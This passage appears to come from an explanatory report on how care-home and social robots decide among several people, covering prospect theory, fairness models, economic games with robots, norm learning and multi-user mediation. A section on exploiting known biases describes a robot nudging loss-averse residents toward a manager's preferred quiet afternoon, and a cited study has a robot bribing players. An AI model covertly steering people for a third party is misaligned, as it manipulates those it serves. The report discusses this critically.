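
With Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61 for gains, people treat a 5% chance as if it were 13% and an 80% chance as if it were 61%. (If there are several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of gaining at least a given amount.) In the example, the certain $100 has a subjective value of 57.5 and the gamble 44.0, so the theory predicts that a person will take the certain $100.

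### A robot arm that expected people to play safe

Kwon and colleagues gave robots this model of people. They first asked 30 online participants to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 fine, while stopping would bring a fine for being late. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. The researchers also varied what participants knew about the odds and whether they had to decide within eight seconds.

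Most participants stopped in every version, even at 5%, where accelerating had the better expected result. They made the best choice 93% of the time when one option was far better than the other, so they weren't simply careless. Prospect theory and the logit model matched their choices equally well at 95%, but prospect theory did much better at 5%.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers judged each model by how well it reproduced the same choices they had fitted it to. With two options, there is only one percentage to reproduce. The logit model can never predict that more than half of people will choose the worse option. Prospect theory has several extra numbers to adjust, so it can match almost any percentage.

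The next experiment tested whether the model was useful. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, most preferred the stable tower. Then, after ten practice rounds, ten people from Stanford University built towers with the real arm, once with each version of its software. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

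When the robot used the logit model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup they wanted and had to replan. When it used prospect theory, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated this version as more efficient, but their overall preference for it was just short of statistically significant.

The theory's prediction in the cup game also depends heavily on the reference point. With Tversky and Kahneman's average values, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory wrongly predicts the risky choice. If people already think of the 20 points as theirs, a collapse becomes a loss of 20. The unstable tower is then worth about −8 compared with the stable one, and the theory predicts caution. A robot therefore can't assume that the average values describe a particular person. It has to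 learn from that person's choices, but Kwon and colleagues warn that the richer model may fit noise when there is too little data.

### What newer tests have found

Later research has mostly supported the idea in simulation. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) simulated an agent whose partner had an unknown attitude to risk. The agent coordinated better when it allowed for that attitude than when it assumed a rational partner.

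*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn what people value by asking them to compare ways of moving through a crowd. Suppose Eva always prefers the long way round because a 1% chance of a collision feels larger to her than it is. A robot that assumes she weighs the odds correctly will overestimate how much she dislikes collisions, and may then make poor choices elsewhere. In simulations, a learner that used prospect theory chose better actions when users were sensitive to risk in this way, but a simpler learner did better when users followed expected utility. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with real users.

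In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people hold a robot's handle and try to reach a target within half a second. The robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax or brace themselves in advance.

Five people braced almost regardless of how likely a push was. One explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". The other five braced more often as the probability of a push rose. They tended to brace in fewer than 10% of trials when it was 10%, and more than half of them braced in over 90% of trials when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating small risks and overestimating large ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in prospect theory. But somebody who judged the odds perfectly might also relax at 10% and brace at 90%, because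 bracing takes effort. Prospect theory fitted the choices about as well as an ordinary statistical curve, and its estimated values changed a lot with the starting settings of the calculation.

People aren't always cautious around robots either. UC San Diego's *How risk averse are humans when interacting with robots* describes a study set in a virtual grocery store where some of the shoppers had COVID. Participants concentrated on the reward for finishing quickly and did not weigh the risk of infection. As in the cup experiment, they went for the certain reward, but here that meant taking a risk instead of avoiding one. So the care-home robot may meet a resident who takes few risks with points or money but still walks too fast to reach the dinner table first.

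### When residents dislike inequality

So far, each person has cared only about their own result. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people also dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. In a group of *n* people, a person's score is:

own result − α × (total by which others are ahead ÷ (*n* − 1)) − β × (total by which others are behind ÷ (*n* − 1))

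The weight α measures dislike of having less than others, and β measures dislike of having more. (This α is different from the one in prospect theory.) Suppose Dev can divide £10 between himself and Ben, and both get nothing if Ben refuses. Dev offers £2 and keeps £8. A purely selfish Ben would accept. Under the formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to him and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses if α is more than one third.

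In the lounge, the film leaves Eva behind the others by 3, 3, 2 and 7 points, or 3.75 on average, so her score falls from 2 to 2 − 3.75α. Dev is ahead of the others by 5 points on average, and his score falls from 9 to 9 − 5β. If all five residents have the same weights, adding their scores gives:

| Option | Total utility | Deduction for inequality | Score if α + β = 1 | Score if α + β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
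| Music | 19 | 8.5 × (α + β) | 10.5 | −6.5 |
| Film | 25 | 7.5 × (α + β) | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Quiet | 21 | 5.5 × (α + β) | 15.5 | 4.5 |

Quiet overtakes Film once the weights α and β add up to more than 2. The values Fehr and Schmidt suggested average about 0.85 for α and 0.3 for β, so Film would probably stay first.

Adding these scores is a simplification that assumes a common scale and identical weights. It also applies a formula for money, which people can count, to enjoyment, which they can only guess at, so Ana cannot know that Dev's afternoon is worth exactly 9.

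In this sum, each extra point of enjoyment for Dev adds 1 but also subtracts α + β, because it puts him further ahead of everybody else. With Fehr and Schmidt's average values, α + β is greater than 1, so the robot would rate the film higher if Dev enjoyed it a little less. The formula may correctly predict that somebody will resent Dev's enjoyment, but that does not give the robot a reason to reduce it.

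### Should it matter what is already on?

Loss aversion makes the robot's choice depend on which option is already in place. Suppose the robot treats that option as everyone's reference point, adds up the gains from a change and subtracts 2.25 times the losses. If it switches from Quiet to Film, four residents gain 10 points in total and Eva loses 6. The result is 10 − (2.25 × 6) = −3.5, so the robot leaves the lounge quiet.

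| On now | Change to Music | Change to Film | Change to Quiet | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | – | +1 | −9.25 | Film |
| Film | −18.5 | – | −16.5 | Film |
| Quiet | −15.75 | −3.5 | – | Quiet |

The residents and their tastes are the same in every row. If the robot also raises each gain and loss to the power of 0.88, as the full theory requires, the value of switching from Music to Film becomes slightly negative, so the robot never changes anything.

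A robot has some reason to give weight to what people are already doing. If Eva has settled down to read, interrupting her for a film may upset her more than the film would please somebody else. People also make plans around what is already happening, and a robot that changed the activity whenever another one scored a point higher in total would be exhausting to live with.

But the starting point may be an accident. If the music is off only because the first person into the lounge switched it off, that seems a weak reason to keep it off all afternoon. The fear of a loss may also be worse than the loss itself. If Eva would forget about the change after ten minutes, a robot that protects her from it leaves the group four points of total utility worse off for the rest of the afternoon.

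A reasonable compromise is to count only the disruption that people actually feel. The robot could require a stronger reason to stop an activity halfway through, but choose afresh after lunch, when nobody is in the middle of anything. It could also ask residents an hour after a change whether they would like to go back. If they rarely want to, it should lower the extra weight it gives to losses.

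### Do people share money with robots?

Economists use simple games to measure attitudes such as generosity, and researchers have begun to play these games with robots. The results show how people treat a robot that has something to gain or lose. This treatment may affect whether people cooperate with a robot that decides among them.

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) ran four versions of the game with 451 students in India and the Netherlands. Each student saw pictures of 18 robots, from toys to surgical machines, and decided how much of ₹250 or €10 to give to each.

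| Version | Students | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money, India only | 222 | 48% |
| Imaginary money, both countries | 84 | 48% |
| Real money | 70 | 35% |
| Real money, after a yes-or-no question about giving | 75 | 18% |

In the versions with real money, the researchers picked one of each student's 18 decisions at random and paid the student what they had kept. Across many earlier experiments, the average gift to other humans was just under 30%. Dev and colleagues did not include human recipients, so we cannot conclude that people are as generous to robots as to each other.

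The last row suggests that much of the giving came from the way the researchers asked. When students first had to say whether they wanted to give anything, they said yes in only 39% of cases. The average of 18% counts each refusal as zero, so those who gave must have handed over nearly half on average. The earlier versions asked only how much to give, and some students may have taken that as a hint that they should give something.

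People gave the most to likeable robots, and likeability predicted gifts better than human-likeness or the household and care tasks people would trust the robot with. *Behavioral-economic Games with Commercially Available Robots* (de Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee, 2024) reports an earlier study of 361 Indian students, in which average gifts of imaginary money ranged from 31% for Cubelets, a set of robotic building blocks, to 74% for Sophia, a robot with a realistic human face. These results suggest that making a robot more likeable may increase what people give it, but they don't show how well the robot serves people.

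### Do people return a robot's favours?

Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023), in *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, had 70 people play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. In each round, each player chose to share coins or keep them. In one version, the players got 7 coins each if both shared and 1 each if both kept. In the other, they got 6 each if both shared and 4 each if both kept, so there was less to gain from cooperating. A player who kept while the other shared got 10 in both versions. The researchers told participants that Cozmo's memory would be erased if it lost.

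In the first round, 80% of people shared when the reward for cooperating was high and 57% when it was lower. Over all 20 rounds, the figures were 40% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. People were more likely to share if Cozmo had shared in the round before, although this analysis was unplanned.

Cozmo chose at random, but 56 of the 70 participants thought it had a strategy. Some said it was responding to them, and others said it had won their trust in order to betray them. A care-home robot that breaks ties with a coin toss should therefore let the residents see the toss, or some may suspect it of taking sides.

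*A psychology and game theory approach to human–robot cooperation* (Hsieh, 2022) reports a second study, in which 60 people played first against an expressionless Cozmo and then against two more, one of which looked sad and the other angry whenever the person kept the coins and the robot shared. People shared 37% of the time with the expressionless robot, 30% with the sad one and 25% with the angry one. The difference between the sad and angry robots was not statistically significant. The expressionless robot always came first, and sharing tended to fall as people played on, so the lower figures don't show that the emotions made people share less. But they give designers little reason to expect that a robot can get people to cooperate more by looking sad or angry.

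*Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) used an investment game with 96 people. In each round, the participant and a partner, a small humanoid robot, each decided how much of 10 units to invest with a second robot, the "banker". The banker tripled the money and returned part of it, minus a penalty for any gap between the two investments. Both players could revise their choices once. One version of the partner moved towards the participant's first choice, while the other mostly stuck to its own.

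People cooperated more with the partner that accommodated them. They preferred a silent, motionless partner when the banker was generous, and one that talked and gestured when the banker was mean. Cooperating meant moving their own investment closer to the partner's, which also reduced the penalty, so some of the cooperation may have been self-interest.

Doing people a favour can also make them help a robot less. In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016), 60 people played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a robot for 50 cents a win. With some of them, the robot lost certain rounds on purpose by changing its gesture, which raised their winnings by 20–25%. As it did so, it said either "Enjoy the extra money" or "I need your help later". After the game, it asked everyone to help with a dull task, describing up to 150 icons aloud. The robot got significantly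 less help from the people it had bribed than from those it had played fairly.

This result conflicts with the others. In *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, people played the prisoner's dilemma with robots and with humans, and were about equally inclined to reciprocate with both. One possible explanation is that people reward cooperation that follows the rules of the game and distrust a gift that breaks them. Another is that the participants didn't recognise the gift. In interviews, only three of the 60 participants mentioned the robot's odd behaviour, and they thought it was a malfunction.

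Each of these games paired one person with one robot, and most of the players were students. The games show that people often react to a robot's past behaviour, so a resident who feels that the robot sided with Dev yesterday may be less helpful to it today. They don't show how five people would share things among themselves with a robot in charge.

### Learning fairness from 188 people

In Montpellier, Victor, Yun and colleagues (2024) used people's choices to build a robot that decides between people. For their paper, *Towards a moral robot*, 188 participants played an online game in which they divided rewards, effort and risks between individuals. The researchers trained a model on these decisions with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model takes account of the parties' age and sex, and whether each is a human or a robot.

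The researchers then ran a form of Turing test, and people judged the model's decisions morally acceptable and similar to those of humans. Finally, they put the model into a robot negotiator, which looked at two people, estimated their characteristics, and divided tokens standing for reward, effort and risk between them. *Socially Aware Robot for Reward, Effort, and Risk Distribution* (Victor, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, presented at a robotics conference that March.

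Separating the three things is useful because a care-home robot that organises the residents to set the tables has to consider who carries the plates, who might slip and who gets the first slice of cake. Surveys about enjoyment don't measure the first two.

But this robot treats a description of what people do as a rule for what it should do. If most of the 188 participants gave the riskier job to men, the robot would do so too, and that would count as a success in a test of whether its decisions look human. The robot also relies on guessing age and sex from appearance, so a frail man of 60 might get the heavy tray because he looks strong. For a real task, the robot should ask people what they can manage and use the model only to suggest a division of work that either person can refuse.

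### Can a robot exploit what it knows?

A robot that can predict people's mistakes can also cause them. Suppose the care home's manager prefers quiet afternoons because they need fewer staff. The robot could turn everything off just before the residents come in and then ask whether anyone wants a change. If the residents are loss-averse, they will often stick with Quiet, and the manager will get the result she wants without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

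The experiments suggest that such influence can work. Dev and colleagues roughly halved the average gift by adding one question. In a game where people earn more by pumping up a balloon but lose the money if it bursts, players took more risks when a robot encouraged them, but not when it was silent. People may also not notice the influence. Only 10% of the participants in the bribery study reported the bribe in a questionnaire, although that robot gained nothing from it.

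Keeping robots ignorant would not solve the problem, because the same knowledge makes them more helpful. The arm in the cup experiment predicted which tower people wanted and kept out of their way, without trying to talk them into a different one. Sadigh and colleagues' cars went further by making other drivers slow down or change lanes.

A robot can't avoid influencing people. Some default has to be in place when the residents arrive, and the robot has to mention one option first. Economists call it a nudge when somebody arranges such details to steer a choice without removing any option. Whether a nudge is acceptable depends largely on whose goal it serves. If Cleo has asked the robot to help her drink more, it can reasonably put a glass of water beside her before she asks. It should not use the same method to sell her lemonade from a café that makes money for the home.

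A useful test is whether the robot could explain what it is doing and still do it. It passes if the explanation is "I put the water here because you wanted to drink more", but fails if it is "I started with silence because you dislike change and the manager is short of staff". Explanations protect people less if they have dementia and can't remember or weigh them, so for those residents the home should list in advance what the robot may encourage. For choices that affect the whole lounge, the robot can vary which activity is on at the start and which it names first, and keep a record that relatives can check. If Quiet wins mainly on the days when it was already on, the robot has probably been choosing for the residents.

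## Can a robot act on the mood and unwritten rules of a group?

Much of what people do in a lounge follows rules that nobody has stated. Residents may lower their voices when Eva starts reading, or leave the chair by the window free for Ben. A robot that asks for votes or utilities will probably not learn these rules, because people rarely think to mention them.

After listing the four methods, Tao points out that people in Japan often have to decide by "reading the atmosphere", which means doing what seems appropriate given the relationships, feelings and peer pressure in a group. Yamamoto, whose book on atmosphere Tao cites, describes it as a standard of judgement with almost absolute power. People may therefore go along with something that few of them would have voted for.

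### From a voice to a facial expression

Hashimoto and colleagues designed a robot called LEI for this problem. In the experiment, it was an animated girl on a laptop screen. Its software has two levels, modelled on the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between quick moral intuition and slower critical thinking. The quick level finds keywords in what a person says and looks up a prewritten reply. The slow level chooses the facial expression and tone of voice for that reply.

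To do this, LEI first scores six of the person's emotions from 0 to 1, using their words and tone of voice. It then calculates:

- happiness = 0.9 × happiness score + 0.1 × surprise
- unhappiness = 0.3 × anger + 0.2 × disgust + 0.2 × fear + 0.1 × sadness

LEI does the same for its own simulated emotions and adds the two results to get the happiness and unhappiness of "the situation". The weights are odd, because a person with the maximum score for sadness and no other emotion gets only 0.1 for unhappiness.

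The scores for society's happiness and unhappiness come from the "social evaluation corpus". To build it, the researchers chose 100 sentences about socially happy things and 100 about unhappy ones. They scored each word from 0.1 to 10 by how often it appeared, then corrected some scores by hand. "Child", for example, has a score of 4.9 for happiness and 1.8 for unhappiness. If a sentence contains several listed words, LEI uses the highest happiness score and the highest unhappiness score among them.

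LEI next predicts what its response will do. If it cooperates, it expects its own and the person's happiness to rise by a factor of 1.2 and their unhappiness to fall by a factor of 0.9. If it refuses, it expects the reverse, with happiness multiplied by 0.9 and unhappiness by 1.2. If it withholds judgement, nothing changes. Society's scores stay the same in every case. LEI then applies these rules in order:

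1. If society's unhappiness is at least 3.0, it refuses to cooperate, and looks and sounds sad.
2. If the situation's predicted happiness exceeds its predicted unhappiness by at least 0.35, it cooperates, and looks and sounds happy.
3. Otherwise it withholds judgement and shows whatever it currently "feels".

The margin of 0.35 is a deliberate status quo bias, so LEI needs a clear reason before it supports what somebody says. Cooperating always improves the predicted result, so a robot that picked the best prediction would support almost anything, and only the thresholds prevent this. None of the three rules uses society's happiness, so the 4.9 for "child" never affects a decision.

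### The found wallet

In the test conversation, a student tells LEI about finding a wallet, says the owner is unknown, asks about keeping it, and finally agrees to take it to the police. Tao publishes the values for one student. The "predicted balance" below is LEI's prediction for cooperating, calculated as 1.2 times the situation's happiness minus 0.9 times its unhappiness.

| Student's statement | Situation's happiness | Situation's unhappiness | Predicted balance | Society's unhappiness | LEI's response |
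|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a wallet | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.2 | Withholds (surprised) |
| Doesn't know the owner | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Withholds (surprised) |
| Asks about keeping it | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 3.0 | Refuses (sad) |
| Agrees to hand it in | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0 | Cooperates (happy) |

LEI only just refused, because society's unhappiness was exactly at the threshold for refusal. If the score had been 2.9, LEI would instead have looked surprised at the idea of keeping the wallet.

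The last row depends on LEI's own mood. The student's happiness of 0.2 and unhappiness of 0 give a balance of only 0.24. LEI's happiness of 0.4 and unhappiness of 0.2 add 0.30, which takes the total past 0.35. Tao counts the robot equally on the assumption that robots deserve moral consideration. Someone who accepts that assumption might still not want the robot counted equally in a care home, where a resident would get less support whenever the robot's simulated mood was poor.

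Scoring single words is also a crude way to detect antisocial plans. "I caught a thief" and "I want to be a thief" get the same score if "thief" is the highest-scoring word in both.

### What the students rated

In late 2020, 19 male students from one laboratory had this conversation with two versions of LEI, one with the decision method and one without. About half started with each version. They rated how natural the responses were from 0 to 5, and the average was 3.9 with the method and 2.9 without it. Twelve students rated the version with the method higher, five rated both the same and two rated the version without it higher. The difference was statistically significant.

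LEI said the same scripted words in both versions, including its good advice to take the wallet to the police, and the method changed only its face and voice. For the student in the table, the version without the method looked surprised four times in a row, even when the student agreed to hand the wallet in. The method replaced the last two surprised responses with a sad one and a happy one. The result shows that a fitting expression seems more natural than constant surprise, but a programmer could have scripted those two expressions. Tao chose all the constants by hand and plans to have software learn better ones.

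A bigger limitation is that each conversation involved only one human, so LEI had no group to read. Tao's introduction mentions a room where one man is laughing, another is smiling and a third is angry. Suppose the first two were as happy as possible, the third was as angry as possible, and LEI added up their scores. Happiness would total 1.8 and unhappiness 0.3, so LEI would respond cheerfully, whereas a person would probably notice the angry man first.

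Tao also gave LEI a form of empathy, in which its emotions move towards the other person's. At each step, LEI closes a share of the gap between its emotions and theirs. That share is 0.7 minus its own disgust, so with disgust at 0.2 it closes half the gap. In a second experiment, 21 male students watched LEI respond to a story about an ill passenger collapsing on the subway. They rated its empathy at 3.0 out of 4 with this feature and 2.1 without it. In a group, someone would still have to decide whose emotions the robot should move towards.

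A person's face can also contradict their words, as when Eva says "I don't mind" through clenched teeth. Hashimoto has since studied a related problem with Tabata, namely how language models handle double binds, or contradictory messages, made up of text and images. Their paper appears in a Saitama Institute of Technology publication list, dated May 2025.

### Learning a norm by watching

A group norm is behaviour that a group expects of its members without having stated it. Fuse's robot tries to infer the norm from what the other members do instead of what they feel.

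Suppose the robot has to choose a television volume between 0 and 100 after seeing what other people choose. In one version of the model, every possible volume *s* earns this reward from each person's choice *c*:

exp(−(*s* − *c*)² ÷ 200)

The reward is 1 if the two volumes match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The robot adds up the rewards, giving recent rounds more weight, and picks the volume with the highest value. If Ana chooses 30 and Ben chooses 50, a volume of 40 earns 1.21 and either person's own choice earns 1.14, so the robot picks 40. If they choose 20 and 60, a volume of 40 earns only 0.27, while 20 and 60 earn 1.00 each. The robot then picks one person's choice, and its random starting values may determine which. It therefore compromises only when people's choices are close, which is not always desirable.

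Fuse tested the model with a quiz that has no right answer. Participants added black dots to a white box until the number of dots seemed, for example, "considerably" large. They then looked at one another's answers and tried again, for five rounds. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had found that people's answers to ambiguous questions converge as they learn one another's answers.

Seven groups each had two students, chosen because their first answers were far apart, and a humanoid robot about 20 cm tall. The average variance of a group's answers, which measures how far apart they are, fell from 347 to 50. Fuse compared these groups with 16 artificial ones, assembled from the answers of four students who never saw anyone else's. The comparison is uneven because most of the artificial groups started with answers much closer together. But three of them started with variances between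 280 and 355 and ended between 203 and 235, so seeing the other answers probably brought the real groups' answers closer together.

### Standing at the right distance

Fuse then applied the idea to the distance people keep from one another. The robot observes the distances between the others, learns which is typical, and moves to where its own distances from them are closest to the typical one.

In the real-world test, a robot 1.3 metres tall gathered around an organiser together with a leader and one of 12 students. The leader stopped partway and then moved on, so the robot had to notice the pause. A comparison robot drove along a fixed path based on how people had moved earlier. The students rated their impressions from 0 to 5:

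| Impression | Robot with the model | Robot on a fixed path |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Responsive | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Friendly | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Selfish | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Mechanical | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The comparison robot could not react to anybody, so it was bound to look bad when the leader stopped. The leader and the organiser were also working with Fuse, which left only one ordinary participant in each group. Still, the other robot adjusted to several people at once in a real room without asking them anything, and LEI's method was never tested on that.

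### How following a norm differs from holding a vote

A robot that follows a group's norms relies on what people do, which may differ from what they would vote for because people influence one another. Suppose the television in the lounge is on every evening because each resident thinks the others like it. A secret ballot could reveal that nobody likes it, but a robot that learned from the residents' behaviour would still switch it on.

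A vote also gives everyone present equal weight, but a robot that learns from behaviour gives more weight to whoever acts most visibly. A resident who spends the evening asleep in a chair contributes almost nothing to Fuse's model. People also adjust to what they see others do, so their choices lack the independence that the jury theorem requires.

Norms are more useful for things that nobody would hold a vote on, such as how close to stand or how loudly to talk. In these cases people mostly want the robot to fit in, and any reasonable convention will do.

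### Robots can shift the norm they are learning

People in a group also watch the robot, as they watch each other. In another of Fuse's experiments, 14 students each did the dots quiz with two robots. One robot's first answer was 20 dots above the student's, and the other's was 20 dots below. Between the first and second rounds, the students changed their answers more than they did when answering alone. By the end, they preferred their fifth answer to their first.

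This suggests that the robots influenced them, although the solo quiz used a different word ("comparatively"), which may have affected how much the answers varied. The narrowing of the group's answers is weaker evidence, because the robots were also moving towards the student. Each robot also learned from the other, so two robots in a lounge could reinforce a habit that no resident started. A robot estimating what people expect should therefore exclude other robots from the calculation.

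Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. With informational conformity, people use others' answers as evidence because they are unsure, as in the dots quiz. With normative conformity, they can see the right answer but go along with the group to be accepted. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested normative conformity with a task that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants said which of three lines was as long as a reference line, after hearing three others answer. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

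Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people or with three small humanoid robots. Adults made more mistakes in those 12 rounds with other people than alone, but not with robots. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots did worse in the same 12 rounds than those who were alone, and 74% of their wrong answers there matched the robots'. They did no worse in the other six rounds, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

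The study didn't test children with human peers, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as other children do. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought the robots. But Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots usually belong to somebody and may pass on their owner's influence.

Robots may still sway adults when a question is unclear, as they seemed to with Fuse's students. But an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues found that robots did not sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge. Fuse's robots changed their own answers in response to the group, which may make people take more notice of them. None of these studies tested residents with dementia, who might be easier to influence than students.

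### How well do newer AI models pick up unwritten rules?

Language models learn many common customs from their training data, but that doesn't help with a rule that exists in only one lounge. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces this problem with the example of a robot starting work in a care home, and tests whether models can learn such rules. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where the other characters follow an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queuing in a particular shape. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

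Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate of the seven language models in these tests, at 55.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so the main difficulty was working out the rule. The best human attempts at each rule averaged 88%, which is higher than an average person would score.

The models learned most from the red crosses they received themselves, less from other characters' crosses, and hardly anything from watching characters who obeyed the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly concluded that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped it only after one of its own moves received a cross. A care-home robot that learned this way would have to annoy residents to learn their unwritten rules. It would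 also get less feedback than the models did, because residents are more likely to go quiet than to signal every mistake immediately.

A model can also learn habits that the group does not require. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a group of AI agents that shared their answers to exam questions only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". Some members also had personal quirks that the group did not enforce. Newcomers with software for inferring the rule often copied the quirks too.

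The researchers then limited responses to 200 words and introduced quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside for them. Most of the AI systems did not become more selective in this way, and their accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply. In the lounge, a similar robot might see Cleo tap the table before every cup of tea and start tapping it too.

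### When the norm is bad

A robot that copies a harmful habit can hurt somebody. If staff have got used to ignoring a resident who calls out often, a robot that learns from them will ignore her too. Fuse acknowledges part of the problem by separating actions from the beliefs behind them. People in a station may all keep to one side to avoid collisions. Fuse's robot learns to keep to that side without learning why, so it cannot tell when the habit no longer prevents collisions.

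LEI is crude, but it sensibly checks for harm to society before anything else. A robot that follows norms needs a similar check, with a better test of harm than a list of scored words. For example, it could answer every call for help, whatever the staff usually do.

In *A Robot Among People*, Pham (2026) argues that robots should bring a group's hidden assumptions into the open and help people renegotiate their norms, instead of smoothing over tensions. This could be tiresome if the robot did it all day, and some residents may prefer to leave a tension alone. But it suits habits that affect one person more than the others, or that the robot is unsure about. For example, the robot could say that nobody else seems to use the chair by the window and ask whether to keep it free. Ben might answer that he has never liked the draught there.

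## How do robots built for several users decide, and how do people react?

A robot that notices Ben's empty chair and then asks him about it combines two methods, watching and asking. Roboticists have begun to design such combinations deliberately, usually for two people who want different things from the same robot.

### Nine ways to handle a disagreement

Civit, Stower and colleagues (2024), in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, listed nine things a robot could do when two users disagree. Most of them correspond to a method with a longer history:

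| What the robot does | Corresponding method |
|---|---|
| Does nothing, or waits for the users to agree | None, because the users settle it themselves |
| Follows one user at random | Lottery |
| Follows the expert, if there is one | Priority rule based on role |
| Picks an intermediate or alternative option | Compromise, such as the median temperature |
| Weights the preferences and follows the most significant | Voting weighted by stakes, or a weighted priority score |
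| Weights the preferences and alternates in proportion | Taking turns, or perpetual voting |
| Runs a multi-objective optimisation algorithm | Social evaluation of outcomes |
| Talks to one user to refine their preferences | Better information for any other method |
| Talks to all users to reach an agreement | Negotiation among the users |

Majority rule is missing, which makes sense because two people who disagree always tie. Multi-objective optimisation often leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing among the options it finds. It typically searches for options that can't be improved for one person without making someone else worse off. In the lounge, Music, Film and Quiet all pass this test because each is somebody's favourite, so the robot would still need a rule for choosing among them.

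In all nine, the robot chooses without predicting how people will respond, although the paper's example calls for such a prediction. A nutritionist tells a home robot that its user should have less sugar, and the user then asks for a soda. If the robot refuses, the user may fetch the soda anyway and ignore the robot's suggestions in future. The value of refusing therefore depends on what the user does next, as it did at the doorway. The robot might do better to offer water. It could then tell the nutritionist that the user accepted it but didn't seem happy, and the nutritionist might agree to a few sodas a week.

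Civit and colleagues also describe four levels of explanation. The robot can act without explaining, give a reason for its action, say that another user disagrees, or pass on that user's reason. The last is the most informative, but it can reveal private information. For example, Eva may not want Dev to know that the lounge is quiet because she has a migraine. The paper proposes these actions and explanations but does not test them.

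### Counting reasons instead of votes

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that weighs people's reasons as well as their preferences. In its example, a robot guides an older person through balance and walking tests to measure frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the older person wants to stop, or the other way round.

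The system represents everything relevant as one of three kinds of argument:

- Option arguments are the possible decisions, here "repeat the test" and "don't repeat the test".
- User arguments are people's reasons, such as "I'm short on time".
- Task arguments come from what the robot observes, such as a possible risk of falling.

Arguments can support or attack one another. Each starts with a base score *b* between 0 and 1, and the two options start equal. To find an argument's final strength, the robot adds up the strengths of its direct supporters and subtracts those of its direct attackers. If the result is *E*, then:

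- strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²) when *E* is above 0
- strength = *b* − *b* × *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²) when *E* is 0 or below

Supporters therefore move the strength towards 1 and attackers move it towards 0. The robot picks the stronger option. If the options tie, it can ask the users for more information.

Suppose every base score is 0.5. The caregiver gives two reasons for repeating failed tests: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient gives one reason against it, that she is short on time. *E* for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²) is 0.2 and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The strength of not repeating is 0.4, so the robot will repeat the tests.

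The care recipient then loses her balance. This supports the argument that she might fall, which counts against repeating, and raises its value to 0.6. *E* is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The value for repeating drops to 0.495 and the value for not repeating rises to 0.505, so the robot changes its decision without any retraining.

This is like a vote that counts reasons, so someone who gives more reasons can have more influence. Where the designers place each reason in the network also matters. If the care recipient adds that she has another appointment soon, the published network treats this as support for her point about time, and the value for repeating falls only from 0.6 to 0.57. If she says instead that she feels unwell, this counts directly against repeating, and the options tie. The caregiver's two reasons are closely related, but both count in full.

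Because the list of arguments is fixed, Civit and colleagues could calculate the robot's decision for every combination of them. In the 262,144 combinations where the caregiver wanted to repeat a test and the care recipient didn't, the robot chose not to repeat in 83% and to repeat in 13%, with ties in the rest. Without the arguments about falling, the figures were 50% and 39%. When the care recipient wanted to repeat the test and the caregiver didn't, a robot that had detected a risk of falling never repeated it. These percentages treat every combination as equally likely, so they show that the design is cautious but don't measure how often the robot would side with each person in a clinic.

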